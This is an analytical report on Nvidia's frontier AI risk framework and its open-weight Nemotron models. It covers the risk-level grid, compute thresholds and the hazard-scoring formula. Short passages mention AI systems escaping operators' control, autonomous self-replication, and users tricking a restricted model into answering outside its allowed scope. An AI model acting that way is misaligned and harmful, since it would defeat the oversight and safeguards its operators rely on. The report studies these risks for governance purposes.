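# Nvidia's frontier AI risk framework and its open Nemotron models

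## Nvidia's safety pledge, its framework and its open models

Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips on which developers train and run most large AI models. It also trains its own models. The best known are the Nemotron language models, which anyone can download, run and retrain. Nvidia's framework for AI risk, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), sets out how the company sorts its AI products by risk, how it scores the harm each could do and who has to approve the riskier ones.

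"Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Nvidia said in its framework that it was not developing any. In June 2026 it released Nemotron 3 Ultra, which it describes as "frontier-scale", and it has since announced a successor family. The framework therefore has to cover models that Nvidia did not expect to be building when it wrote the framework, and that other people can download to their own computers.

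### The Seoul commitments

Nvidia had promised to publish such a document. On 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to voluntary pledges called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds the text of the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory promises to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company must set thresholds, the points at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. It must explain how it chose them and give concrete examples of intolerable situations, and it should take advice from trusted parties, including its home government.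 A threshold can be based on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, but someone must be able to check whether a model has crossed it.

The most demanding commitment is that a company will continue developing and deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk stays below the thresholds. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. It also promises to assess risk before deployment and, where appropriate, during training, to have insiders and outsiders attack the model to find dangerous behaviour, to assign staff and money to the work, and to explain publicly how outsiders take part.

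The commitments contain no penalty for a company that breaks them. A signatory may also change its approach later if it says so publicly and gives reasons. The security duties cover "unreleased model weights", the learned numbers that make up a model, so a signatory can still give its weights away once it judges the risk tolerable. Meta and Mistral AI, both original signatories, were already doing so.

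Nvidia joined the safety pledge late. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an update of 7 February 2025 that added organisations to the list, and MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, named them as Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. The update came on the Friday before the Paris summit opened on Monday, so Nvidia had one weekend before its framework was due.

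### What Nvidia published

Barnaby Simkin, Nikki Pope, Leon Derczynski and Christopher Parisien wrote the framework. They described how the process Nvidia already applied to its AI products, from shop cameras to self-driving cars, would extend to a frontier model if Nvidia ever built one.

The process has two stages. The Preliminary Risk Assessment (PRA), done during design, gives each model a model risk (MR) level from 1 to 5, set by whichever is riskiest of its capabilities, intended use and autonomy. The level determines how much scrutiny follows and who has to sign off. In the Detailed Risk Assessment (DRA), engineers describe the product and its use, list the hazards (specific ways it could lead to harm) and score each one from 1 to 64. They then choose controls and estimate the residual risk, which is the score with those controls in place. Nvidia stores the results in the model card,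 the document it publishes with each model.

How far all this meets the pledge depends on how frontier AI is defined. The Seoul signatories define it as general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, while Simkin and colleagues define a frontier model as one that "exceeds" them. A model that only matches the most advanced ones therefore falls under the Seoul commitments but outside Nvidia's definition. Under that definition, a company is developing a frontier model only if it is training one that will surpass all others, so in 2025 most developers could have denied doing so as truthfully as Nvidia did. The commitments bind a signatory only for its frontier models, so a narrower definition means the pledge covers fewer models.

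The other choice was to look beyond the severe risks that the Seoul text asks a framework to address. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares the published documents of twelve companies. It distinguishes Nvidia's and Cohere's from the rest because they focus on the risks of particular fields of use as well as on catastrophe. Nvidia names four hazards that a frontier model might bring: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and discrimination on a large scale. METR found capability thresholds, the feature closest to what the signatories promised, in nine of the twelve documents, but not in Nvidia's.

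### When Nvidia published it

The copy of the framework on Nvidia's website is marked "Applicable from August 2025", but the first edition appeared earlier, probably in the second half of March 2025, about five weeks after the Paris deadline. In mid-March, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of such documents, still included Nvidia among seven signatories that had published nothing. METR's comparison dated March 2025 counts Nvidia's framework as the twelfth and links to the web address where it is now. METR also moved Nvidia to the list's group of companies that had published.

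Most of the text seems to have stayed the same between March and August. METR quoted three passages from the early edition: a promise to keep the framework up to date, a rule that only essential staff may initially handle the weights of a model with frontier capabilities, and a limit on retraining such models in one of Nvidia's own tools. All three appear word for word on the same pages of the August copy, 1 and 12. None of the dated works in the footnotes is later than 2024, which also suggests that the text changed little.

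If Nvidia made any substantive change to its framework, it was most likely at the end. In March, METR did not credit Nvidia with conditions for halting development or with accountability arrangements, but the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) credits it with both. The support for both is on the last two pages of the August copy, where Nvidia mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" and teams with authority to intervene in launches. Either Nvidia added that passage after March or METR read it more generously the second time. The second explanation is quite possible, because METR also raised Cohere's tally between the two editions without listing a new version of Cohere's document.

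The reason for the August date is unclear. The European Union's AI Act began to apply to providers of general-purpose models that month, but Nvidia does not mention the Act in the framework, and the timing may be a coincidence.

No later edition of the framework is known, though Nvidia may have revised it during 2026. In December 2025, METR gave version numbers for the revised policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none for Nvidia's. Nvidia promised to review the framework "regularly" but set no interval, whereas Microsoft schedules a discussion of its own framework every six months and Amazon revisits its own at least once a year. The sentence about having no frontier model in development is therefore best read as describing Nvidia's position in 2025.

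### What a user receives

What Nvidia can do about a risky model depends on which parts of it the company releases. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain. Nvidia calls its models "open-source", a term that many people reserve for models whose training data and code are public too.

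Simkin and colleagues distinguish four kinds of product. The simplest is the model file, which contains code and weights but comes without a user interface or the hardware to run it. A container packages the model with the software it needs, so it runs the same way on different computers. Nvidia defines a system as a set of parts that work together, take input from users or surroundings and deliver a complete service, usually with a clear purpose, such as the software that steers an automated vehicle. It does not count a model file or a container as a system.

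The web-based inference API falls between the file and the system. Inference means running a trained model, and an API lets one program send requests to another. The user sends text over the internet, and Nvidia's computers run the model and send back the answer. Nvidia offers this service mainly so that developers can try a model before building it into a product. It does not treat the service as a normal system, because the service has no defined purpose or cannot affect its environment. But it does apply some of the controls that suit a system: it can record use, cap the number of requests and restrict inputs and outputs.

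An agent is a program in which a model chooses steps and carries them out, for instance by browsing the web or calling other software, with or without a person's approval at each step. A guardrail is software that checks or changes a model's inputs, outputs or tool calls while the model runs. It might reject a request for malware before the model receives it, or remove a home address from the model's answer.

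Neither is part of the weights. When Nvidia runs the model, it decides whether a guardrail is on and whether the model may act as an agent, but anyone who downloads the weights makes those decisions for their own copy. For example, a cap on requests to Nvidia's servers can slow down a user who wants to generate ten thousand pieces of disinformation in a day, but a user who runs the model on their own hardware has no cap unless they install one. METR makes the general point that safeguards on deployment work only as long as the developer keeps the weights secure and in its own possession.

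Nvidia accepts part of this. Simkin and colleagues concede that a downloadable model leaves fewer opportunities to reduce risk, but add that residual risk is not always higher in a model than in a system. That is reasonable, since a model that translates menus is less dangerous than a badly built car. For Nemotron, however, the relevant comparison is between the same capable model offered through an API and released for download, and Nvidia has fewer controls over the downloaded version.

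The model file comes with a model card, which states the model's intended use, limits and test results. Nvidia relies on the card to tell developers what to watch for when they build the model into their own systems, but the card cannot stop someone from misusing the model deliberately.

### The Nemotron models

Nvidia released four Nemotron models between December 2025 and August 2026 and announced a fifth for 2027. The larger ones use a design called mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters are active for any given piece of text. The total number of parameters indicates how much memory a model needs, and the number of active parameters roughly indicates how much computing it does for each word.

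| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | about 30 billion | about 3 billion |
| Nemotron 3 Super | March 2026 | about 120 billion | about 12 billion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4 June 2026 | 550 billion | 55 billion |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 11 August 2026 | – | – |
| Nemotron 4 Super | announced 1 December 2026, due early 2027 | – | – |

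Size limits who can use an open-weight model in practice. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, Ultra's weights take up about 1,100 gigabytes. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, they still take up about 275 gigabytes. Running Ultra therefore requires a server with several high-end chips, which a company, a university or a state can rent or buy but a hobbyist mostly cannot. With the same compression, Nano needs about 15 gigabytes and fits on a good desktop graphics card.

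In March 2026, Nvidia launched the Nemotron Coalition, a group of AI companies that work with it on open models. One member, Mistral AI, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but METR did not count it among the twelve companies with a published framework at the end of 2025.

Nvidia spends heavily on models and charges nothing for them, which can help it sell its other products. It makes most of its money from hardware, and every organisation that downloads a model needs something to run it on. Nvidia also supplies software for adapting, testing and serving models, so a free model can draw developers towards the rest of its range. A firm that makes its money by selling access to its models would be giving away its product if it published the weights.

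Nvidia may also have a defensive reason to release open models. In February 2025, MLex noted that Nvidia's share price had just plunged after news of a free model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly had not needed the most powerful chips. If other companies' free models can make investors doubt demand for Nvidia's hardware, Nvidia has good reason to want popular free models that suit its own chips. This motive is inferred from Nvidia's business and is not stated in the framework, but it would explain why Nvidia keeps releasing larger models in the form that leaves it the least control.

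## Sorting models by capability, use case and autonomy

When engineers carry out the Preliminary Risk Assessment (PRA), a trained model may not exist yet. They therefore score a description: what the model should be able to do (its capabilities), where people will use it (its use case) and how much it will do without asking anyone (its autonomy). The highest score becomes the model risk (MR) level:

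MR level = max(use case, capabilities, autonomy)

The level determines which parts of the Detailed Risk Assessment (DRA) are compulsory for that product and which are only recommended.

The level can change because Nvidia reviews its assessments periodically and repeats them when, for example, the technology matures, engineers change a component significantly, the operating conditions change, or a hazard turns out to be severe or frequent. If the level goes up, Nvidia must put the stricter oversight in place before releasing the new version.

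### The grid

Simkin and colleagues give examples for each score but say the list is incomplete, so engineers have to judge how to score any industry or capability it leaves out.

| Score | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail; entertainment; no intended industry | Object detection; clustering; recommendation; machine translation | Inference API, with or without a user interface |
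| 2 | Manufacturing; financial services; education; agriculture | Image or speech synthesis; visual reasoning; text generation | Deterministic agent |
| 3 | Healthcare; robotics; transportation; politics | Molecule discovery; image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent |
| 4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification; wide variety of distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight |
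| 5 | – | Wide variety of undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent without user approval |

No intended use scores 5. A product can therefore reach MR5 only through its capabilities or its autonomy, even if an army uses it.

Taking the highest score stops a harmless feature from offsetting a dangerous one. If Nvidia averaged the scores, a fully autonomous agent (5) that detects objects (1) in a shop (1) would score about 2.3 instead of 5. The drawback is that several high scores count no more than one. A non-deterministic agent that searches for new medicines in a hospital scores 3 on all three criteria and gets MR3. A program that spots scissors in pictures of an operating theatre also gets MR3, although it scores 3 on one criterion and 1 on the other two.

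The rule also tends to give products higher MR levels. Of the 100 possible combinations of scores, one gives MR1, 7 give MR2, 19 give MR3, 37 give MR4 and 36 give MR5. Most of Nvidia's products may still be at the lower levels, since real products are not spread evenly over the combinations, but one high score is enough to move a product to a higher level.

### Nvidia's examples with the numbers filled in

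Simkin and colleagues explain the criteria with an object detection model, which finds and labels things in pictures. They describe its risk in words, such as "relatively low", without assigning levels. The table applies the grid to their examples and to the perception module of an automated vehicle, the software that recognises what is on the road. The scores are based on the assumption that a model which only reports what it detects scores 1 for autonomy.

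| Product | Use case | Capabilities | Autonomy | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that monitors shop stock under supervision | 1 | 1 | 1 | MR1 |
| Detector that recognises surgical instruments | 3 | 1 | 1 | MR3 |
| Agent that monitors a shop entrance with human oversight | 1 | 1 | 4 | MR4 |
| Agent that monitors a shop entrance alone | 1 | 1 | 5 | MR5 |
| Perception module in an automated vehicle | 3 | 1 | 1 | MR3 |

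A shop and a hospital can use the same detector, but a missed box makes the shop's stock count wrong, while a missed clamp could be left inside a patient.

The result for the shop entrance is odder, because an agent that works there alone is rated MR5, two levels above the surgical detector and the same as a frontier model. Simkin and colleagues say only that greater autonomy raises the risk, because the system can intervene without authorisation. MR5 may be reasonable if the agent can lock the doors with customers inside, but it is far too high if the agent can only change the number on a display.

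Nvidia has made much the same point elsewhere. Nvidia's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, a post for developers, sets out four levels of autonomy, which roughly explain the terms that the framework leaves undefined:

- Level 0 is an inference API, where one request leads to one call to one model.
- Level 1 is deterministic: the system makes several calls in an order that its designers fixed in advance.
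- Level 2 lets the model choose between paths at fixed points, and an engineer can still list every path.
- Level 3 lets the model choose tools and revise its plan freely, so the possible paths soon become too numerous to list.

The grid then splits the most autonomous systems by whether a person oversees them. But Nvidia also tells developers that more autonomy does not inherently mean more risk. Most of the risk comes from the tools a system can use, such as to buy something, send an email or move a robot. Even a fully autonomous system can be fairly safe if it has no sensitive tools and something checks its output before use. The grid doesn't account for tools, so a highly autonomous agent with read-only access gets MR5, while a more constrained agent that can spend a customer's money may get MR3.

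The vehicle's perception module is at MR3 because transportation scores 3. Simkin and colleagues say it would stay there even with perfect perception and backup systems, because the level reflects the stakes of the task, not how well the product performs it. The example also depends on treating the module as the product. A self-driving car makes turns without its passenger's approval, so the whole car could reach MR5 on autonomy.

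In the last example, Nvidia moves a product from transportation to defence. Its level rises from MR3 to MR4, and a business unit leader has to approve it before release, even if the software has not changed.

### When the level can come down

Nvidia's general rule is that typical safeguards never lower a product's initial MR level. A filter or a backup system can reduce the hazard scores in the DRA, but the product still gets the scrutiny that comes with its initial level. This is sensible, because otherwise a team could promise safeguards at the design stage and avoid the review that would check whether they work.

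Simkin and colleagues later make an exception, which they acknowledge contrasts with the rule. Engineers can move a model from MR5 to MR4 if they define its operational design domain (the conditions in which the product is supposed to work), test the model in those conditions, and then technically prevent anyone from using it outside them. On that wording, a ban in the licence would not be enough.

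Suppose a bank wants to use a general language model rated MR5 to answer questions about mortgages. Engineers would test it on mortgage questions and build a service that accepts no others. They could then describe what the service does, so its capabilities would no longer be "undefined". That may be why Nvidia's example stops at MR4, where the grid has "distinct" capabilities. But if the engineers assessed the mortgage service as a new product, they could classify it as text generation for financial services and rate it MR2.

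The two rules are compatible if a safeguard makes the same product safer while a restriction turns it into a different product, with different answers to the PRA's three questions. In practice, safeguards and restrictions are hard to tell apart. Software that rejects questions about anything but mortgages restricts use, but it is also a guardrail, and Simkin and colleagues list limits on a model's inputs among the ordinary ways to reduce a hazard. They also recommend human approval as a safeguard for high-stakes decisions, yet adding it to an autonomous agent lowers the autonomy score from 5 to 4.

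A team that wants a lower level therefore has a reason to call its guardrail a use restriction. But a user who tricks the mortgage service into answering other questions is using an MR5 model again, and Nvidia does not say how hard a restriction must be to bypass before it counts.

### How the wording can set the level

The capabilities column gives engineers the most room for interpretation. Quill, a hypothetical chatbot, answers questions, writes code, summarises documents and translates. Its developer offers it through an inference API for no particular industry. Quill scores 1 for both use case and autonomy, so its level depends on how the engineers describe its capabilities.

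| Description of Quill | Matching entry in the grid | Level |
|---|---|---|
| It generates text | Text generation | MR2 |
| It answers questions, writes code, summarises and translates | Wide variety of distinct capabilities | MR4 |
| It is a general-purpose assistant | Wide variety of undefined capabilities | MR5 |

All three descriptions are true, but under the first, engineers only have to record their test results, while under the last they have to complete a detailed risk assessment and get approval from an independent committee.

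A careful engineer would choose the last description, and there is no evidence that Nvidia picks its words to avoid scrutiny. Nvidia could also apply the maximum rule within each column, so that a model always gets the highest entry that fits, which would rule out MR2 for Quill. But someone would still have to decide whether Quill's capabilities are "distinct" or "undefined", and the answer may depend on how long they spend listing them.

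The use-case column has a similar weakness. A chatbot for schools scores 2 and one for hospitals scores 3, but one for no particular industry scores 1, even though schools and hospitals can both use it. The low score makes sense for a clustering algorithm, which is useful almost anywhere and rarely dangerous. It makes sense for a general model only if the model scores high in the capabilities column, which again depends on how the model is described.

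The entries also show little about how good a model is at anything dangerous. "Text generation" is a format that includes poems, fraudulent emails and working attack code. At the top of the grid, a weak general chatbot and the most capable one in the world both have a "wide variety of undefined capabilities", so MR5 indicates how broad a model is, not how capable.

Simkin and colleagues admit that their simplified method has "known challenges around reliability", but they do not say what these are. One way to find out would be to have a second person score the same products independently. Ansari (2026) used a second rater in *Beyond Training* to check a four-point scale of how ready tools for governing AI are. The second rater scored 7 of the 20 tools, agreed with the first on 5 and differed by one point on 2. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement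 is perfect, was 0.74 when large disagreements counted for more and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Seven tools is a small sample, as Ansari acknowledges, but the framework contains no such check, even though two engineers who disagreed about Quill could place it three levels apart.

### The argument over training compute

Simkin and colleagues at Nvidia believe the company's criteria are "a more effective proxy for risk than relying on compute thresholds". Compute thresholds are based on the total number of operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26.

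*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an Nvidia A100 chip can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, about 1,000 of these chips would need a year to reach the EU's threshold.

Nvidia is right that compute alone is an incomplete measure of risk. It doesn't account for where people will use a model, so a small surgical detector would fall far below the threshold even though its mistakes could injure patients. The link between compute and capability is also weakening. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker, a critic of compute thresholds, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". One reason is that a model can do better after training if its operator lets it reason for longer or try many answers. Ansari suggests a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 training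 operations might then take only 10^24, a tenth of the EU's threshold.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk, but defend it as a first filter. They think it should be used to pick out models for closer study, and that safeguards should be chosen based on later tests. Compute suits this role because a developer can estimate it before training starts and calculate it easily afterwards, and an outsider, such as the company that rents out the computers, can verify the figure. Using less compute to stay under a threshold also generally makes the model less capable. Risk estimates and capability tests indicate risk better, but Heim and Koessler think they are too difficult or come too late to serve as a first filter.

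The PRA is also a first filter, so this is the right standard for it. Nvidia's criteria are easy to apply and available early, but hard to verify. An outsider who knew how much compute went into Quill could check that amount against a threshold, but could not prove that its engineers were wrong to write "distinct".

Nvidia offers little evidence for its claim that the criteria work better. Simkin and colleagues cite an *Issue Brief* on the components of safety frameworks from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The *Issue Brief* does not make the comparison. It leaves the differences between capability, compute and risk thresholds to future briefs, and describes capability thresholds as current best practice.

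The follow-up, the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), would have served Nvidia better. It warns that a compute threshold is at best an initial filter, because it can miss small models with harmful capabilities and catch large harmless ones. It also says that capability thresholds alone may not account for how people will use a system, which supports Nvidia's decision to score the use case. However, the paper does not assess anything like Nvidia's grid.

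Researchers also disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes three camps: those who favour well-designed thresholds, those who would avoid them, and those who would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk.

Microsoft's practice is close to the third position. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft gives an initial capability assessment to any model whose pre-training, the main training run, used more than 10^26 operations, and to any other model it expects to have frontier capabilities. Nvidia argues well against relying on compute alone, but gives no reason to ignore it. It could have kept its grid and added a similar compute threshold, so that a large training run prompted a second look at any model engineers had entered as "text generation".

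### Testing what a model can do

Most of the other published frameworks rely on capability thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines these as levels of dangerous capability, set in advance, that trigger stronger protections when a model crosses them. A company therefore has to find out what the model can do, usually by testing it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how its member companies assess a model in two steps. A company first checks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm without safeguards. Meta's example is "PhD level proficiency in biology", which could help someone develop a biological weapon. If the model has such an ability, the company judges whether its safeguards reduce the danger enough to deploy the model or continue training it. Microsoft repeats its assessments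 at least every six months, because better tools and further training can make an existing model more capable.

Testers might measure how well Quill finds and exploits software flaws. The result would be the same whichever description its engineers had chosen. The test would also distinguish a weak chatbot from a strong one, which the MR5 entry cannot do.

The PRA is useful where capability thresholds have gaps. Threshold tests require a working model, so their results arrive after the design stage. A surgical detector would never cross a threshold for hacking or biology, but the PRA puts it at MR3 because of its use in surgery. Companies also often write vague thresholds. Across twelve companies, Stelling and colleagues found that many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. They want thresholds that are precise enough to give a clear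 signal and tied to the tests the company runs.

Nvidia could use both methods, setting a risk level with the PRA at the design stage and then running capability tests to confirm or raise it. Simkin and colleagues partly do this. They limit who may handle the weights once a model shows frontier capabilities, but they set no test score for deciding when a model has them.

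## Scoring individual hazards

Engineers use the MR level to decide how closely to examine a product, and the five-step Detailed Risk Assessment (DRA) to work out what could go wrong with it.

Nvidia wants to use one scale for very different kinds of harm. Simkin and colleagues point out that engineers already have mature methods for assessing safety and security, but those methods are harder to adapt to Nvidia's other principles for trustworthy AI. With a common scale, a team could decide whether a control that reduces one risk is worth the increase it causes in another.

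### Describing the product

The first step, the use case specification, covers the product's goals, architecture and development process, the people it affects, and its operational design domain. For a model that processes images, the domain includes what the surroundings look like. For a surgical instrument detector, that might mean the lighting, the camera angle and how much the instruments overlap. This description then helps developers choose test images.

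Engineers must also list any condition that affects the model's predictions but that they can't measure or haven't labelled. If nobody recorded which test images contain glare, for example, the results can't show whether glare makes the detector miss clamps. A general chatbot is much harder to describe, because no set of test questions covers everything people can ask it. Simkin and colleagues give this open-endedness as the usual reason frontier models are difficult to assess.

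Nvidia fits the assessment into a V-model, a common way to plan engineering work. Engineers break the product's requirements into smaller parts down the left side of the V. They then test each part against its matching requirement up the right side, ending with the whole product. Nvidia uses separate Vs for the system, the model and the dataset. For example, if a surgical system has to warn a nurse about a missing clamp, the model has to recognise clamps, and the dataset has to include pictures of partly hidden ones.

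When a model has no set use, Nvidia applies controls only to the model and the data, because the customer builds the system later. Nvidia can remove dangerous material from the training data or train the model to refuse certain requests. It can't rely on an alarm, a nurse's approval or a cap on requests, since it doesn't know whether the customer will include them.

### Finding the hazards

Engineers start from Nvidia's repository of potential hazards, which links each hazard to the part of a product it affects. Nvidia built the repository from consultations, market data and four public collections of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, including the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD.

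Incident reports are a useful addition to expert judgement, as a hospital study of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) shows. In this method, which comes from the aerospace and car industries, a team lists the ways a process could fail and ranks them. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, had two teams of hospital staff apply it to the use of two antibiotics, then compared the results with three years of incident reports. Nine of the 22 relevant incidents were of kinds that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were missed doses. The sample is small, but it shows that a group of specialists can overlook a common failure that has already been recorded.

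A repository of past incidents is less useful for a model with new abilities. For frontier models, Simkin and colleagues therefore add "speculative risks that may or may not be present" and plan to stress-test models in extreme but plausible scenarios. They name four hazards in particular:

- **Cyber offence:** someone uses the model to find or exploit weaknesses in computer systems.
- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model helps someone develop or use weapons of mass destruction.
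- **Persuasion and manipulation:** AI content spreads disinformation, supports influence operations or erodes democratic values.
- **Discrimination at scale:** AI systems treat people unfairly or unlawfully across a large number of decisions.

Nvidia's list of hazards leaves out loss of human control, meaning systems that act against their operators' wishes and that the operators can't reliably stop. The omission is odd because Nvidia uses autonomy to sort its products, and classifies an agent that acts without user approval as MR5. Nvidia also suggests stopping models from setting themselves new goals or carrying out long tasks. It seems to treat autonomy as making other hazards worse rather than creating a separate one.

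One of the sources Nvidia cites for its list is OpenAI's 2023 statement on frontier risk. In it, OpenAI named cybersecurity, persuasion, the same four types of weapon, and "autonomous replication and adaptation", which roughly means that a model copies itself and keeps itself running. Nvidia added discrimination and left out replication, without giving a reason, as Stelling and colleagues also note. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* lists loss of control as a separate category.

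Nvidia's list of four hazards is not exhaustive, so a stress test could still lead engineers to add the hazard of an agent escaping oversight. But a team that used only that list could rate an agent MR5 for its autonomy and never score that hazard.

### The formula

Engineers score each hazard with this formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Simkin and colleagues call the first bracket severity and the second observability. They give every grade a value:

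| Term | Lowest | | | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low probability: 1 | Low: 2 | Medium: 3 | High: 4 |
| Duration | Transient: 0.5 | Intermittent: 1 | – | Permanent: 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual or cumulative: 0.5 | Rapid: 1 | – | Instantaneous: 2 |
| Detectability | Easily detectable: 0.5 | Hard to detect: 1 | – | Latent fault: 2 |
| Predictability | Localised: 0.5 | Uniform: 1 | – | Random: 2 |

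The lowest possible score is 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1, and the highest is 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64. Frequency, severity and observability each range from 1 to 4, so they have equal weight.

Suppose that Quill, the hypothetical chatbot, has two hazards. Very rarely, it writes a hidden flaw into a hospital's software, and the flaw later erases patient records suddenly, at random and permanently. Quill also often invents references to books that don't exist. The invented references are intermittent, instantaneous, hard to detect and spread evenly across its users.

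| Hazard | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Erased patient records | 1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) | 16 |
| Invented references | 4 × (1 + 2) × (1 + 1) | 24 |

The erased records get the worst possible grade on four of the five terms but score only a quarter of the maximum because such an erasure is so unlikely. A measure of risk should take probability into account, but most people would want to know how many patients were affected before ranking this hazard below made-up books.

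The formula has no term for the number of people harmed. The flaw scores 16 whether it erases the records of one patient or a million. The formula also leaves out how badly each person suffers, beyond how long the harm lasts and how quickly it begins. Nvidia lists "localised" under predictability, as the opposite of "random", and doesn't define it further, though the word sounds like a measure of scale. Leaving out the number of people matters most for the four frontier hazards, because the main reason to worry about a biological weapon or large-scale discrimination is how many people it could harm.

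A slow onset can also lower the score of a serious harm. If a hiring model rejects qualified women year after year, engineers might grade the hazard as frequent, permanent, gradual, latent and uniform, which gives 4 × 2.5 × 3 = 30. The same discrimination with an instantaneous onset would score 48. A slow hazard leaves more time to intervene, but the extra time helps only if someone notices the hazard.

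Nvidia doesn't state whether its frequency grades apply per request, per user or per year. Suppose Quill writes its dangerous flaw once in a million requests and answers ten million requests a day. The flaw is very unlikely in any one request, but it appears about ten times a day. Engineers could defend a frequency grade of 1, which would give the hazard a score of 16, or a grade of 4, which would give it 64.

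It is even harder to estimate how often a harm will occur when someone causes it on purpose. A company can count how often a part fails, but the number of people who will try to misuse a new model depends on what they want and what they learn from each other. Stelling and colleagues find it unclear how Nvidia's engineers arrive at any of the grades.

### Nvidia's disinformation example

Nvidia doesn't prescribe a control for each hazard because it considers its products too varied. Engineering teams choose their own controls and judge each one by which part of the hazard's score it improves. They can filter the training data or block harmful prompts to make a hazard less frequent, and restrict inputs and tools to make it more predictable. Human approval and gradual release slow its onset. Teams can shorten it by withdrawing access after they discover misuse and by rehearsing emergencies in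 advance.

Simkin and colleagues illustrate this with a model that someone could use to spread disinformation. They give a starting score of 49 and list three controls:

| Control | Effect |
|---|---|
| Block toxic prompts | Makes the hazard less likely |
| Limit the rate of requests | Slows its onset |
| Add an implicit watermark, a hidden pattern in the output | Makes it easier to detect |

The residual score is 5. Nvidia doesn't publish the grades behind either number.

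The formula can't produce a score of 49. A hazard with the worst grade on every term scores 64, and the smallest possible improvement lowers frequency, severity or observability from 4 to 3, which gives 3 × 4 × 4 = 48. The five terms combine in 324 ways but give only 36 different scores. This calculation isn't Nvidia's, but anyone can repeat it from the published values.

A residual score of 5 is possible. If the starting score should have been 48, there are two ways for the three controls to reduce it to 5. One begins with disinformation that is frequent, intermittent, instantaneous, latent and random:

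1. The starting score is 4 × (1 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 48.
2. Blocking prompts lowers frequency from high to very low, so the score falls to 12.
3. Rate limiting changes the onset from instantaneous to rapid, which brings it to 8.
4. The watermark makes the disinformation easily detectable, which leaves 1 × (1 + 1) × (0.5 + 2) = 5.

The other way also requires the prompt filter to lower frequency from the highest grade to the lowest, so the example depends on a very effective filter. Stelling and colleagues observe that Nvidia does not justify this drop. The rate limit would also not apply to a downloaded copy of the model.

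The only scored hazard in Nvidia's framework has a score of 49, which the framework's formula can't produce. Either nobody checked the score against the formula or Nvidia calculated it by a method it doesn't describe, so an outsider can't use the example to learn how Nvidia grades a hazard. The score doesn't prove that Nvidia's engineers miscalculate real risks. Nvidia labels the example a template, so the number may be a placeholder. It could also be an average of several people's scores or a leftover from an earlier formula.

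An outsider also can't tell whether 5 is low enough, because Nvidia sets no maximum residual score. In the last step, evaluation, engineers compare the residual risk with the initial risk and record any trade-offs between Nvidia's principles. Nvidia also wants them to consider a product's cumulative risk, but doesn't explain how to combine the scores. Eight hazards at 5 have the same total as one hazard at 40, though a team would probably want to handle the two cases very differently.

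### Do the relative scores hold up?

Nvidia's answer to complaints about exact numbers is that people perceive risk differently, so the exact size of one risk "does not provide much insight". Simkin and colleagues consider it far more useful to compare relative levels of risk across models and types of risk. On this view, it hardly matters whether disinformation scores 48 or 49, as long as engineers can see which hazards are worse and which controls help.

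The defence works when engineers compare one hazard before and after a control, because the score always falls if the control improves one grade and leaves the others unchanged. It also works when one hazard is at least as bad as another on all five terms, because the first cannot score lower. The size of a drop is less informative, since a "high" probability need not be four times a "very low" one. A fall from 48 to 12 therefore does not show that a product has become four times safer.

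Hazards of different kinds usually differ in both directions, one more frequent and the other more lasting, and their order can then depend on the values that Nvidia happened to choose. Suppose Nvidia had given the worst grades for duration, onset, detectability and predictability a value of 3 instead of 2. The grades would still run from best to worst in the same order, but Quill's hazards would swap places:

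| Hazard | Score with a top value of 2 | Score with a top value of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Erased patient records | 16 | 1 × (3 + 3) × (3 + 3) = 36 |
| Invented references | 24 | 4 × (1 + 3) × (1 + 1) = 32 |

Nvidia doesn't explain why it chose 2. The relative scores are therefore least reliable for comparing different types of risk, which Nvidia considers their most valuable use.

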